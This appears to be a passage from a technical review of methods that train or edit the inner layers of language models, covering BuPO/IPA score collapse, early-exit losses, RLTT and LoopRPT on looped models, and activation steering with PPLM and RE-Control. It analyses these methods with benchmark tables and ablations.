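|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.66 | 80.29 | 23.20 | 18.60 | 47.44 |
| GRPO only | 76.88 | 82.41 | 32.19 | 28.85 | 55.08 |
| 30 steps on layer 6, then GRPO | 81.09 | 84.90 | 36.88 | 31.15 | 58.51 |
| 50 steps on layer 6, then GRPO | 62.66 | 79.00 | 14.17 | 12.60 | 42.11 |
| 70 steps on layer 6, then GRPO | 14.14 | 25.20 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 9.89 |

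The average weights the benchmarks equally, so the 60 AIME problems count for half of it and the 500 MATH problems for a quarter. It is therefore sensitive to performance on hard problems, where the damage was worst at 50 steps. Between 30 and 50 inner steps, the model lost more than half its accuracy on AIME24 but only six points on MATH500, where it ended about one point below the untrained model. A developer who tested on MATH500 alone might have thought the 50-step run was merely disappointing. At 70 steps the damage was obvious on every benchmark, and the model failed all 960 of its attempts at AIME25.

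Testing three run lengths isn't enough to find the best one. It could be 15 steps or 40, and a broad range of lengths might work about equally well. Scores fell faster as training continued, by an average of 16 points from step 30 to step 50 and another 32 from step 50 to step 70.

### GRPO did not repair the damage

All of these runs ended with a long GRPO phase. In runs of 300 steps, GRPO had 270 steps after the shortest inner phase, 250 after the middle one and 230 after the longest. These differences are too small to explain the results. 300 steps of GRPO added only 7.64 points to the untrained model, so 20 fewer steps can hardly explain a 16-point drop.

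A shortage of correct answers might explain the 70-step run's result, since GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. At the 70-step model's final accuracy on AIME24 (2 correct answers in 960), about 98% of groups would contain no correct answer, leaving almost nothing to reinforce on hard problems.

This explanation works less well for the 50-step run. If all problems were equally hard, a model with 14% accuracy would get at least one answer right in about 70 of every 100 groups. The true share would be lower because some problems are much harder than others, but the model probably still had plenty to learn from. Even so, 250 steps of GRPO didn't bring it back to where it started.

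GRPO may have undone part of the damage. The published scores come from after the GRPO phase, so they don't show how far the model had fallen before the switch. GRPO did a lot of repair if the model was at 20% then, but none if it was already at 42%. Testing the model at the switch would show this and whether a longer GRPO phase might eventually repair the rest. But a developer who trains an inner layer for 20 steps too many can't count on ordinary training to fix the model, even when that training lasts five times as long as the inner phase.

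### Results on the other models

Tan and colleagues ran the same comparison on Qwen3-8B and the two OctoThinker models. BuPO had the highest average on all four models:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | BuPO | Gain over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.44 | 55.08 | 58.51 | 3.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.49 | 64.23 | 66.36 | 2.13 |
| Llama-OctoThinker-3B | 1.68 | 18.58 | 19.59 | 1.01 |
| Llama-OctoThinker-8B | 3.75 | 24.11 | 27.79 | 3.68 |

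The gains are uneven across benchmarks. On Qwen3-8B, BuPO beat GRPO by 4.58 points on AIME24 but scored slightly lower on MATH500 (87.76 against 88.05). On OctoThinker-3B, nearly all of the gain came from MATH500. That model solved AIME problems in well under 1% of attempts with either method, and AIME scores make up half of its average.

The model samples its answers at random, so its score would vary a little between repeats of the same test. For the two Qwen3-4B averages, sampling gives the difference a standard error of at most about one point, so a gain of 3.43 points is unlikely to be due to sampling alone. Training is random too, and two GRPO runs with different seeds might well end up a point or more apart. Each method appears to have had one run per model, so the published scores don't show how large that variation is.

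The comparison may also slightly favour BuPO. All the algorithms used the same general settings, which may have suited some better than others. Reinforce++ left Qwen3-4B at 45.03, below its untrained score, yet on OctoThinker-8B it beat GRPO by more than two points and came within 1.4 points of BuPO. BuPO also has two extra settings, the layer and the number of inner steps. The step ablation used the same four benchmarks as the main comparison, so using it to choose the best number of steps would slightly inflate BuPO's scores.

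Average accuracy measures how reliable a model is. Tan and colleagues also report Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts at a problem is correct. They took $n = 300$ answers per problem, counted the correct ones, $c$, and calculated

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{n-c}{K}\bigg/\binom{n}{K}$$

averaged over problems. A problem that a model solves in 3 of 300 attempts adds only 1% to its average accuracy, but about 70% to its Pass@100. BuPO beat GRPO at every value of $K$ up to 256 on three of the models, and on Qwen3-4B at every value except 256. The largest gains were on the Llama models, where Pass@256 rose by 7.48 points on OctoThinker-3B and 7.93 on OctoThinker-8B.

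This could mean that BuPO lets a model solve a wider range of problems, but Pass@256 also counts lucky guesses as correct. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would find the right one within 256 tries about 23% of the time. A weak model whose guesses vary more will therefore tend to score higher, even if it reasons no better.

### The rule for choosing a layer

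Tan and colleagues choose the layer before training, by measuring entropy while the model answers problems from the MATH test set. For each feed-forward network, they apply the unembedding matrix and softmax to its output and to its input, and subtract one entropy from the other:

$$\Delta H^l_{\text{FFN}} = \text{Ent}\left(F^l\right) - \text{Ent}\left(\text{Norm}\left(H^{l-1}+A^l\right)\right)$$

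where $\text{Ent}(v)$ is the entropy of the distribution read from a vector $v$, averaged over all the generated tokens. The input is the running sum after the attention module, normalised as the network itself would receive it. The rule then selects

$$l^* = \max\left\{\,l : \Delta H^l_{\text{FFN}} > 0\,\right\}$$

That is the last layer whose feed-forward network raises the entropy. Suppose the four example words have their original distribution at the input to one such network, with an entropy of 1.21 nats, and equal probabilities at its output, with an entropy of 1.39. The change is +0.18, so the rule selects this layer unless a later one also has a positive change.

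In Qwen3-4B, the last positive change comes at layer 6. Tan and colleagues interpret the model's three regions (exploration, integration and convergence) as gradual reasoning, in which the middle layers draw on stored knowledge. In the Llama models, the change is still positive at the second-to-last layer, and the distribution narrows abruptly at the end.

These profiles seem fairly stable within a model family. Qwen3-14B's profile has the same general shape as those of the smaller Qwen3 models, and the base version of Qwen3-4B resembles the version with further training. The extra training that turned Llama into OctoThinker also changed the profile very little. Tan and colleagues infer that architecture and initial training largely determine the profile. They found similar profiles when the models answered other kinds of questions.

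*Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) reads a distribution from every layer of several language models and finds that entropy stays high through the early and middle layers, then drops sharply in the last few. This supports the general movement from uncertainty to commitment, but it offers less support for a contrast between gradual Qwen and abrupt Llama models, because the paper describes the sharp late drop as consistent across models. The two results don't strictly conflict, since this paper measures the entropy of whole layers, while the Qwen-Llama contrast concerns the change in entropy across feed-forward networks. The paper proposes using the uncertainty in the middle layers while the model is answering, without training those layers on the reward.

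Calling a positive entropy change "exploration" may overstate what it shows. The method does not normalise the feed-forward output, so a short output vector gives high entropy whatever its direction. Halving the vector in the four-word example raises the entropy from 1.21 to 1.34 nats without changing the ranking of the words. A feed-forward network that contributed little to the running sum could therefore show a large positive entropy change and appear to be exploring.

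Tan and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between a module's output and the running sum it adds to, which avoids this problem. In the lower layers of the Qwen models, the feed-forward output is nearly at right angles to the running sum, which suggests that it adds new information. In the middle layers it points partly against the sum, and in the upper layers partly along it. This is some evidence for three regions that doesn't rely on entropy, though it doesn't show that the boundary lies exactly at layer 6.

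The rule depends on the sign of the entropy change, so a small difference near zero can alter which layer it selects. In Qwen3-4B the change stays near zero from layer 7 to layer 26, and a slightly positive value at layer 20 would have moved the choice there. In DeepSeek-Math-7B, an open model trained for mathematics, the change across the feed-forward networks is consistently negative. If that holds at every layer, the rule cannot select one. Tan and colleagues measured that model's entropy but did not include it in their BuPO experiments.

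### Does the choice of layer matter?

On Qwen3-4B, the choice of layer hardly affects the final average score. Tan and colleagues trained layer 6, 26 or 35 for 30 steps and then switched to GRPO. In the revised version of their paper, the three averages lie between 57.98 and 58.51, a spread of about half a point, so retesting the same three models could easily change their order.

Layer 6 had no clear advantage, as it should have if BuPO worked by building up reasoning from the bottom of the network. The result fits better with the benefit coming from something common to all three runs, perhaps the brief change of objective or the use of hidden states without normalisation, which made a large difference on AIME24.

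On Qwen3-8B, by contrast, training a different layer from the one the rule picked cut the average from 66.36 to 53.56, which is more than ten points below GRPO alone but still five above the untrained model. The drop of almost 13 points is too large to be explained by sampling, so the rule did pick the better layer here.

It isn't clear why the two models differ. They have the same number of layers, similar entropy profiles and the same recommended layer. Qwen3-4B has tied embeddings and Qwen3-8B doesn't, but nobody seems to have tested whether that matters. Training the wrong layer may also cause over-alignment sooner. If the safe number of steps differs between layers, developers can't tune the layer and the length of the phase separately. Runs on Qwen3-8B that vary both the layer and the number of steps would show whether the bad layer is always harmful or is just safe for fewer steps.

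For a developer, the Qwen3-8B result matters more than the Qwen3-4B one. On Qwen3-8B, BuPO scored 2.13 points higher than GRPO when the rule picked a good layer, and 10.67 points lower when it trained the wrong one. On these figures, BuPO would have to pick a good layer about five times out of six to match GRPO on average.

### Does the inner reward cause the gain?

IPA rewards an inner layer and stops training the layers above it, so the gain might come from the inner reward or from letting the upper layers change less at the start. An experimenter can separate these explanations by training the upper layers less without rewarding an inner layer.

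The revised paper by Tan and colleagues includes such controls for Qwen3-4B. Lowering the learning rate of the upper layers, so that each update changes them less, gave an average of 58.12, which is 3.04 points above GRPO and almost nine tenths of BuPO's gain. The remaining gap of 0.39 points is well within the sampling error. On this evidence, a developer could get nearly all of BuPO's benefit by lowering the upper layers' learning rate.

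Freezing layers completely gave only 55.65, almost three points below BuPO. This result favours the inner reward, because freezing is a closer match for what IPA does to the upper layers. If leaving those layers alone were enough, freezing should have done about as well as BuPO.

The two controls are hard to reconcile if all that matters is how much the upper layers change. Perhaps slowing those layers' training moderately helps, but stopping it completely does more harm than good. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) makes this plausible, though it studies a different method, LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains small added matrices whose capacity depends on their rank. Under ordinary supervised training, according to earlier work that the paper cites, the most active 30% of layers account for more than 80% of the gradient. Under GRPO, the top 30% accounted for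 only 35.7%, close to an even share. Cutting the rank from 32 to 20 in the layers with the weakest signal lowered accuracy on the evaluation problems.

The weak-signal layers were evidently doing something useful. The paper conjectures that they handle formatting, numerical precision and coherence. Reducing the rank of added matrices is a different intervention from freezing whole layers, so the finding only makes it more plausible that freezing does harm. Cutting the rank lowered evaluation accuracy but did not change the reward during training, so a developer who watched only that reward would have missed the drop.

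The score for layer 35 also complicates the learning-rate explanation. IPA on that layer trains 35 of the 36 layers, so it barely slows the upper part of the network, yet it did about as well as IPA on layer 6. Slower upper layers therefore can't fully explain the gain at layer 35.

The improvement over GRPO on Qwen3-4B is probably real rather than the result of an unlucky GRPO run, because three other recipes scored close to GRPO's 55.08 and did not reach 58. RLOO, another algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem, scored 54.00, Proximal Policy Optimization scored 55.22, and the freezing control scored 55.65. The cause of the improvement is much less certain, and the learning-rate control gives a strong reason to doubt that rewarding an inner layer is necessary.

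It would be useful to run the same control on Qwen3-8B and the Llama models, and to test a version that keeps the lower learning rate for longer. If accuracy then levelled off without collapsing, slowing the upper layers would be simpler and safer than BuPO, since it applies the reward to the policy that generates the text.

### Scores that changed between versions

In the first version of their paper, Tan and colleagues reported an average of 59.68 for layer 26 on Qwen3-4B, the best of the three layers and more than a point above layer 6, the one their rule selects. The later version reports 57.98, below layer 6. In the first version, they had also linked layer 26's strong score to a sharp rise in entropy during its inner phase, which they interpreted as useful exploration. The later score no longer supports that link.

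The new figure differs by 1.70 points, half of BuPO's gain over GRPO on this model. If it comes from a fresh training run, the difference gives a rough idea of how much results vary from run to run. If it comes from retesting the same model, the difference is larger than usually expected from sampling. Either way, this is a reason not to read much into gaps of a point or so between layers or controls.

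The results for OctoThinker-3B contain a smaller inconsistency. One table lists its BuPO score on AIME25 as 0.42 and another lists 3.86, which correspond to about 4 and 37 correct answers out of 960. The published average of 19.59 matches the lower score. With the higher score, the average would be 20.45 and the gain over GRPO would rise from 1.01 points to 1.87. This discrepancy hardly affects the case for BuPO, but it does affect any claim about how well the method works on hard problems with a weak model.

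Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of either the gains or the collapse (the scores in *OISD* look copied). In a replication, repeating each recipe with several random seeds would be more informative than adding another model. A handful of runs might be enough to confirm a gain of three points over GRPO. Detecting the 0.39-point gap between BuPO and the learning-rate control would take roughly 75 runs of each if repeated runs typically differed by 1.70 points, as the two scores for layer 26 did. A single pair of runs should be enough to detect the collapse, a drop from 58.51 to 9.89.

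## Do other ways of training inner layers cost final performance?

Researchers found this problem in image classifiers before they found it in language models. Huang and colleagues (2018) wanted a network that could stop early on easy images. In *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, they attached an extra classifier to an inner layer of a ResNet, a standard design, and trained it together with the final classifier. This lowered the final classifier's accuracy by up to 7%. They suspected that the early layers were learning features useful for an immediate answer at the expense of features that later layers could build on. The drop was much smaller in a DenseNet, where each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers directly. Their own design, MSDNet, uses such connections.

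Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, went further and cut the early layers off from the final loss. They divided a ResNet into modules, gave each its own classifier and let no gradient pass between them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the error rate rose from about 7% with ordinary training to about 10% with two modules and about 25% with sixteen. The early modules had discarded information that their own classifiers didn't need but later modules did. Adding a loss term that rewarded each module for retaining information about the picture recovered much of the lost accuracy. These results don't settle whether a similar loss of information explains the collapse under IPA, because the later modules in these networks were at least trained on the early modules' output.

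### Weighing an early loss against the final one

A language model can also save time by stopping early. If an inner layer already gives one token a high enough probability, the program can use that token and skip the remaining layers. Developers usually train a model for this with a weighted sum of losses, one for each layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{L}\alpha_i\,\mathcal{L}_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

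where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the average negative log-probability that layer $i$ gives to the correct next token. Bae (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms*, describes two common choices, equal weights and weights that grow in proportion to depth. In a 36-layer model, the second choice gives layer 6 about 0.9% of the total weight and the last layer 5.4%. IPA on layer 6 gives that layer everything.

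A short calculation shows why the weights matter. Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the final loss and $g_e$ the gradient of an early loss, both taken over the weights that the two outputs share. One small step of size $\eta$ down the weighted sum changes the final loss by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_f \approx -\eta\left(\alpha_f\lVert g_f\rVert^2 + \alpha_e\, g_f\cdot g_e\right)$$

The first term always lowers the final loss. The second raises it whenever the two gradients conflict. Suppose the early gradient is three times as long as the final one, and the cosine between them is −0.8. With weights of 1/3 on the early loss and 2/3 on the final one, the bracket is −0.13 (in units of $\lVert g_f\rVert^2$), so the final output gets worse. With weights of 0.1 and 1, it is +0.76, so the final output improves. When $\alpha_f$ is zero, as in IPA, any conflict makes the final output worse.

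Bae's experiments fit this picture. They started from Gemma 2B, an 18-layer open model from Google, which Bae converted into a smaller model that runs the same nine layers twice. After the conversion, Bae trained it on another 15 billion tokens with a loss on the output of the first pass as well as the second. These are average accuracies on seven benchmarks:

| Weight on first pass, second pass | Final output | First-pass output |
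|---|---|---|
| Before early-exit training | 51.7 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3 | 50.5 | 49.8 |
| 0.1, 1 | 52.5 | 47.1 |
| 0.1, 1, with the first pass also imitating the second | 52.6 | 48.0 |

The larger early weight lowered the final output's score by 1.2 points, and the smaller one caused no visible drop. The gain of 0.8 or 0.9 points may come from the extra training text, and if so, it could be masking a small drop. Timing also mattered, because when Bae added the early loss during the conversion, while the model was still learning to work with shared layers, the final output got significantly worse even with the small weight. BuPO puts its inner-layer phase first, but it starts from a model that has already finished its initial training.

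Even with direct training, the lowest layers can't produce usable text. Bae trained every decoder layer of T5-large, an older Google model, to produce summaries. Summaries read from the first or second layer scored close to zero and were abnormally long. To fix this, Bae allowed output from only two layers, one partway up and one at the top.

*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi and colleagues, 2024) made early exits practical in larger language models. It combines a weighted early-exit loss with layer dropout, which randomly skips layers during training, later ones more often. All layers share one unembedding matrix, as they do in IPA. During generation, the early layers draft several tokens and the remaining layers check them, so the last layer still determines the output. This made summarisation up to 2.16 times as fast. Elhoushi and colleagues caution that the dropout rate and the size of the early-exit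 loss need tuning to avoid reducing the last layer's accuracy.

### Why recent models gain less from exiting early

Newer models leave less room for this kind of saving. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, measured how many layers a program could skip if it knew in advance how closely each inner layer's scores matched the last layer's. For each model, they chose the matching threshold that skipped the most layers while costing at most five percentage points of accuracy. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems:

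| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU (%) | Layers skipped on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69 | 2.13 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26 | 4.48 |

For Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the BuPO experiments, 0.62% of 36 layers is about a fifth of a layer per token.

Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to training that leaves fewer layers redundant. In Pythia-12B checkpoints from early in training, the similarity between inner layers and the last one rose almost linearly with depth. By the end of training, it stayed low through the middle layers and rose only near the top. Instruction tuning pushed this rise to later layers in Qwen3-4B. Larger models tended to leave more room for early exits, as did dense models compared with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights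 for each token. But GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, had the highest figures in the table, so architecture alone can't explain the differences.

These measurements were made by applying the model's own unembedding matrix to the inner layers, so some of the mismatch may be drift, where a layer could hold a good prediction in a form that the matrix can't decode. Wei and colleagues also note that further training can make early exits work better. Still, if a recent model's inner layers are far from producing its final distribution, a reward applied to one of them probably has to change that layer a lot, which would make conflict with the final output more likely than in an older model with redundant layers.

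### Rewarding every loop

A looped language model applies the same block of layers several times before it writes each token. Ouro, an open looped model, normally makes four passes. The unembedding matrix can turn the hidden state after any pass into a next-token distribution, and a learned exit mechanism estimates when to stop. Ouro's inner states are therefore already meant to be decoded into text, unlike those at layer 6 of Qwen3-4B.

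Reward Latent Thought Trajectories, or RLTT, uses this feature. Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, sample answers from the last pass and score them exactly as GRPO does, but spread the credit over all the passes. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RLTT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i,t}\frac{\hat A_i}{G\,|o_i|}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\omega_k \ln P^{(k)}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})\right] + \beta D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(P^{(K)}\,\|\,P^{(K)}_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

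where $P^{(k)}$ is the distribution after pass $k$, $K$ is the number of passes, and the weights $\omega_k$ add up to 1. The KL penalty averages the divergence over the tokens of the answers. It compares only the last pass with a frozen copy of the starting model, and its weight $\beta$ is 0.001. The first part has the same form as the first update of IPA, which would put all the weight on a single inner layer.

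Williams and Tureci trained two sizes of Ouro-Thinking, a version tuned for reasoning, for 140 steps on problems from MATH. They compared RLTT with GRPO under the same settings (BeyondAIME is a harder set in the style of AIME):

| Benchmark | 1.4B, GRPO | 1.4B, RLTT | 2.6B, GRPO | 2.6B, RLTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.4 | 81.2 | 79.0 | 86.0 |
| AIME24 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| AIME26 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
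| BeyondAIME | 6.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| GSM8K | 91.7 | 90.3 | 93.9 | 94.0 |
| Average of four non-maths tests | 59.5 | 64.8 | 65.2 | 71.8 |

On AIME24, the larger model improved by only five problems, from 5 solved to 10, but the gain held up when Williams and Tureci sampled answers with ten random seeds (17.7% rose to 32.3%). The one decline, on GSM8K with the smaller model, may have occurred because RLTT was limited to 512 tokens per answer, while GRPO was allowed 3,072.

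Length limits also account for much of the advantage. RLTT made answers shorter, so more of them reached a result before the cut-off. On MATH-500, RLTT's lead over GRPO on the larger model was 36 points with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 9 points with 4,096. A longer limit might shrink it further. Williams and Tureci point out that the reward has no explicit bonus for brevity, but training cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, so many long answers would have earned no reward. Still, a 9-point lead at twice the training length suggests that RLTT did not damage the final output.

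The earlier passes improved as well. When Williams and Tureci stopped the larger model after two passes, it scored 81.2 on MATH-500 after RLTT training and 66.2 after GRPO training. They also checked whether the reward had made the first passes copy the last one. On 30 AIME problems, the hidden states' similarity to the final ones rose from 0.849 after one pass to 0.869 after two and 0.978 after three, so later passes were still changing the state.

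The choice of weights $\omega_k$ mattered little. Williams and Tureci tried equal weights, weights that increase with each pass, and weights set by Ouro's exit probabilities, and MATH-500 scores ranged from 85.0 to 86.8. Equal weights gave the last pass only a quarter of the credit and produced the best AIME24 score, 36.7, but scored 59.1 on the coding test MBPP, below GRPO's 61.3. In Bae's converted Gemma, by contrast, even an early weight of one third was too high.

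Rewarding intermediate passes can also work when a separate language model grades them. Williams and Tureci describe LSRL (2025), which turns the intermediate states of Huginn, another looped model, into text for the grader. LSRL raised accuracy by 4.27 points on GSM8K and 2.06 on MathQA, but required many calls to the grader.

### LoopRPT's entropy bonus and trust region

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopRPT*, also train every pass of Ouro, but they reward the prediction of existing text. Their training data consists of competition problems with written solutions, and they concentrate on the fifth of tokens about which the model is least certain. For the correct next token $w$, the reward after pass $k$ is

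$$R(k) = \ln P^{(k)}(w) - \ln P^{(k_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{teacher}}(w) - \lambda\,(k - k_{\text{ref}})$$

The teacher is a running average of the model's recent weights, and $k_{\text{ref}}$ is the pass at which the teacher would stop. The last term penalizes extra passes. With the paper's settings, $\lambda$ is between 0.02 and 0.03, so another pass is worthwhile only if it raises the correct token's probability by at least about 2% to 3% of its current value.

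The full loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PG}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}} + 0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

The first part trains the choice of when to stop. Tang and colleagues add random noise to the hidden states to get varied attempts, and sample a stopping point from each noisy run. The second part raises the probability of the correct token after every pass, with more weight on passes that earn a higher reward.

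The third part concerns the entropy of the stopping decision. Tang and colleagues call it a bonus that prevents the model from settling too early on one stopping point. However, the term in their printed formula is the entropy itself, and adding entropy to a loss would discourage variety, so the sign is probably a mistake. With either sign, the term does nothing directly to keep the next-token distribution spread out.

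The KL term acts as a trust region, limiting how far the model can move from the teacher. The teacher keeps 99.5% of its old weights at each update, so it trails the model by roughly 200 updates. The KL term therefore slows drift but doesn't tie the model to its starting point, whereas RLTT's frozen copy does.

LoopRPT also preserved final performance. When the 2.6B model used all four passes, its accuracy on the hardest tokens rose from 34.52% to 38.10%. Its GSM8K score rose from 81.76% to 85.36%, compared with 82.41% after ordinary next-token training on the same data. When the model could stop early, it averaged 2.28 passes on the hardest tokens, down from 3.51. The 1.4B model gained less on the hardest tokens and on GSM8K, but more on MATH500, the full MATH test set and MBPP.

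The ablations give little evidence that the safeguards prevented collapse. On the 1.4B model, average next-token accuracy with all four passes rose from 55.23% before training to 56.14% after it. It reached 55.89% without the stopping loss and the KL term, and 55.52% without the loss on the passes and the entropy term. The model did not collapse in either case, but Tang and colleagues removed the parts in pairs, so the separate effect of each safeguard is unknown. They also found that a moderate KL weight worked best and a strong one reduced the gains.

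For comparison, Tang and colleagues trained Ouro with plain GRPO, which applied no reward to the inner passes, on the same data and for the same number of steps. The 1.4B model collapsed, with its GSM8K score falling from 78.17% to 4.17% and its score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, from 70.97% to 28.84%. Its MMLU score hardly changed. They blame the difficulty of assigning credit to the separate passes when the reward reaches only the last one.

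That explanation can't hold in general, because Williams and Tureci improved Ouro with GRPO. The two groups used different versions of Ouro, different problems and probably different learning rates. Formatting may also explain some of the fall. The GSM8K test required an exact answer format, whereas accuracy on MATH500, which was scored by a program that recognises equivalent answers, fell only from 20.60% to 12.60%. But formatting can't explain the fall of nearly 12 points on ARC-C, a science test that Tang and colleagues scored from the probabilities of the answer choices.

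### Which safeguard matters?

Keeping the final loss active is the best-supported way to preserve final performance. RLTT, LoopRPT and early-exit training with a small early weight all keep training the final output and preserve its performance. IPA alone doesn't train the final output, and it collapses. The calculation with conflicting gradients gives a reason to expect this. But an active final loss doesn't always prevent damage. With it active, GRPO still collapsed on Ouro and Bae's model still dropped 1.2 points. The final loss also isn't needed at every step, since BuPO can gain from a short phase without it.

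The case for a KL penalty is weaker. Tan and colleagues ran GRPO on Qwen3-4B without one and the model improved, so the lack of a penalty can't by itself explain the collapse under IPA. In the RLTT experiments, GRPO and RLTT had the same penalty, so comparing them doesn't show whether either needed it. A penalty might still have prevented the collapse under IPA. If it compared the full policy with its starting version, it would send a gradient down from the last layer as soon as the two began to differ. This would in effect restore a kind of final loss, but one that preserves the old output without improving it.

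Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026), in *A Transformer Architecture Alteration to Incentivise Externalised Reasoning*, come closest to testing a KL penalty on an ordinary model. They want models to do less hidden computation and more of their reasoning in writing. They first taught Qwen3-4B to imitate its full-depth predictions while stopping at inner layers, then used reinforcement learning with the reward

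$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,(\text{average exit layer}) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{base model})$$

Over 380 steps, accuracy on questions about what other people know or believe rose from 47% to between 55% and 60%, while the share of layers in use fell from 98% to about 95%. Coherence stayed slightly below that of the unmodified model throughout, so most of the gap probably came from the imitation stage or the change in architecture. The results are preliminary, with 60 questions at each checkpoint. They also don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the policy that stops early also generates the text. If an early exit produces a bad token, the answer gets worse and the reward falls, whereas under IPA layer 6 never has to generate any text.

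An architecture with readable inner states also seems to help. DenseNet lost less than ResNet, and RLTT tolerated heavy weighting of Ouro's early passes. Bae found that first-pass outputs were better when the passes shared all their weights than when each pass had its own small adjustments. Bae suggests that, with fully shared weights, training the last pass also trains the first. Sharing also avoids a mismatch that occurs under IPA, where upper layers keep their old weights while the layers below them change. Yet Ouro has all these features and still lost much of its performance in one GRPO run.

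Two experiments would better separate these explanations. All three weightings that Williams and Tureci tried include the last pass, so the first experiment would give the second pass all the credit, with no KL penalty. This would amount to IPA on a looped model. If Ouro trained this way for several hundred steps without collapsing, its architecture would be the main explanation. The reverse experiment would train the last layer of Qwen3-4B with GRPO at full weight and also reward layer 6 with a weight of 0.1. If that model kept improving well past step 50, the missing final loss would be the more likely explanation.

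## How much fluency is lost when activations are pushed directly?

A developer can also move hidden states without training the model, by using a program to edit its activations (the numbers its layers compute) while it generates text. IPA moves hidden states only by changing the weights, so nobody chooses how far the states move. With direct editing, the developer sets the size of the push and can undo it by switching it off, but too large a push still ruins the text.

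### Following a classifier's gradient

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, pushed GPT-2's writing towards a chosen topic or sentiment. A small attribute model estimates the probability that the text has the wanted property $a$. For a topic, it adds up the next-token probabilities of a list of words. For sentiment, it is a classifier with a single layer. The program then follows the gradient of that estimate to edit the stored keys and values, $C$, which are what the attention modules keep about earlier tokens:

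$$\Delta C \leftarrow \Delta C + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta C} \ln p(a \mid C+\Delta C)}{\lVert \nabla_{\Delta C} \ln p(a \mid C+\Delta C)\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the formula normalises the gradient's length. The program takes 3 to 10 such steps before each new token.

Dathathri and colleagues warn that these steps alone would quickly produce unrealistic text, so they added two safeguards. The first is a KL term, with a weight of 0.01, that pulls the edited next-token distribution back towards the original. The second is to sample from a blend of the two distributions, with 80% to 95% of the weight on the edited one. They also tested generating several passages, discarding repetitive ones and keeping the one that the attribute model scored highest. Human raters judged whether each passage was on target and how fluent it was, from 1 to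 5. An older model, GPT, supplied the perplexity of the passages:

| Task and method | On target (%) | Fluency | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, unedited | 11.1 | 3.60 | 39.9 |
| Topic, unedited, best of several | 15.8 | 3.68 | 38.4 |
| Topic, edited | 46.9 | 3.39 | 43.6 |
| Topic, edited, best of several | 51.7 | 3.52 | 44.0 |
| Sentiment, unedited | 19.3 | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| Sentiment, unedited, best of several | 41.5 | 3.65 | 44.6 |
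| Sentiment, edited | 39.6 | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| Sentiment, edited, best of several | 73.7 | 3.29 | 46.6 |

For topics, editing quadrupled the success rate and lowered fluency by 0.21 points. For sentiment, it lowered fluency by 0.75 points, while choosing among unedited passages achieved the target sentiment slightly more often with no loss of fluency. Editing for sentiment was only worthwhile when combined with selection. Perplexity hardly changed when sentiment editing lowered fluency most. All the edited passages were produced with both safeguards, the KL term and the blend, so these losses occurred despite them, and the comparison doesn't show how much either one helped.

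In a separate comparison on positive sentiment, training the weights produced less fluent text than editing with selection. GPT-2 fine-tuned with reinforcement learning scored 3.31 for fluency, against 3.68 for editing with selection, and its perplexity was 217.

### Following a predicted reward

RE-Control, a method from Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, replaces the attribute classifier with a value function. This is a network of two or three layers that reads the last hidden state and predicts the reward the finished answer will get. The reward comes from a model trained on human preferences. Before each token, the program adds a correction $u$ to the hidden state $s$ and improves it by gradient ascent:

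$$u \leftarrow u + \eta\,\nabla V(s+u)$$

RE-Control has no KL term and relies on taking only a few small steps to keep $u$ short. At the chosen settings, this seems to be enough to preserve fluency. On a set of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, Vicuna-7B's average reward rose from 5.89 to 6.21, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to the dataset's reference answers 75.6% of the time, up from 57.6%. Diversity rose from 0.816 to 0.824 and coherence from 0.568 to 0.579. Across the other three combinations of model and dataset, neither measure fell by more than 0.006.

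Neither measure is exactly fluency, though. Diversity is the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are unique, so a response in which a fifth of each are unique scores only 0.008. Coherence compares the response's meaning with the prompt's. An ungrammatical answer that stayed on topic and didn't repeat itself could score well on both.

When Kong and colleagues increased the step size, the reward rose and then fell. When they increased the number of steps, the reward rose, fell and rose again, while diversity and coherence dropped to nearly zero. They call this evidence of over-optimisation. A recovering reward is a poor reason to keep pushing the activations if the text is already incoherent and repetitive. They chose their settings by the sum of reward, diversity and coherence on 1,000 validation prompts. For Vicuna-7B, losing all diversity and coherence would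 lower that sum by about 1.4, so a larger gain in reward could outweigh the loss.

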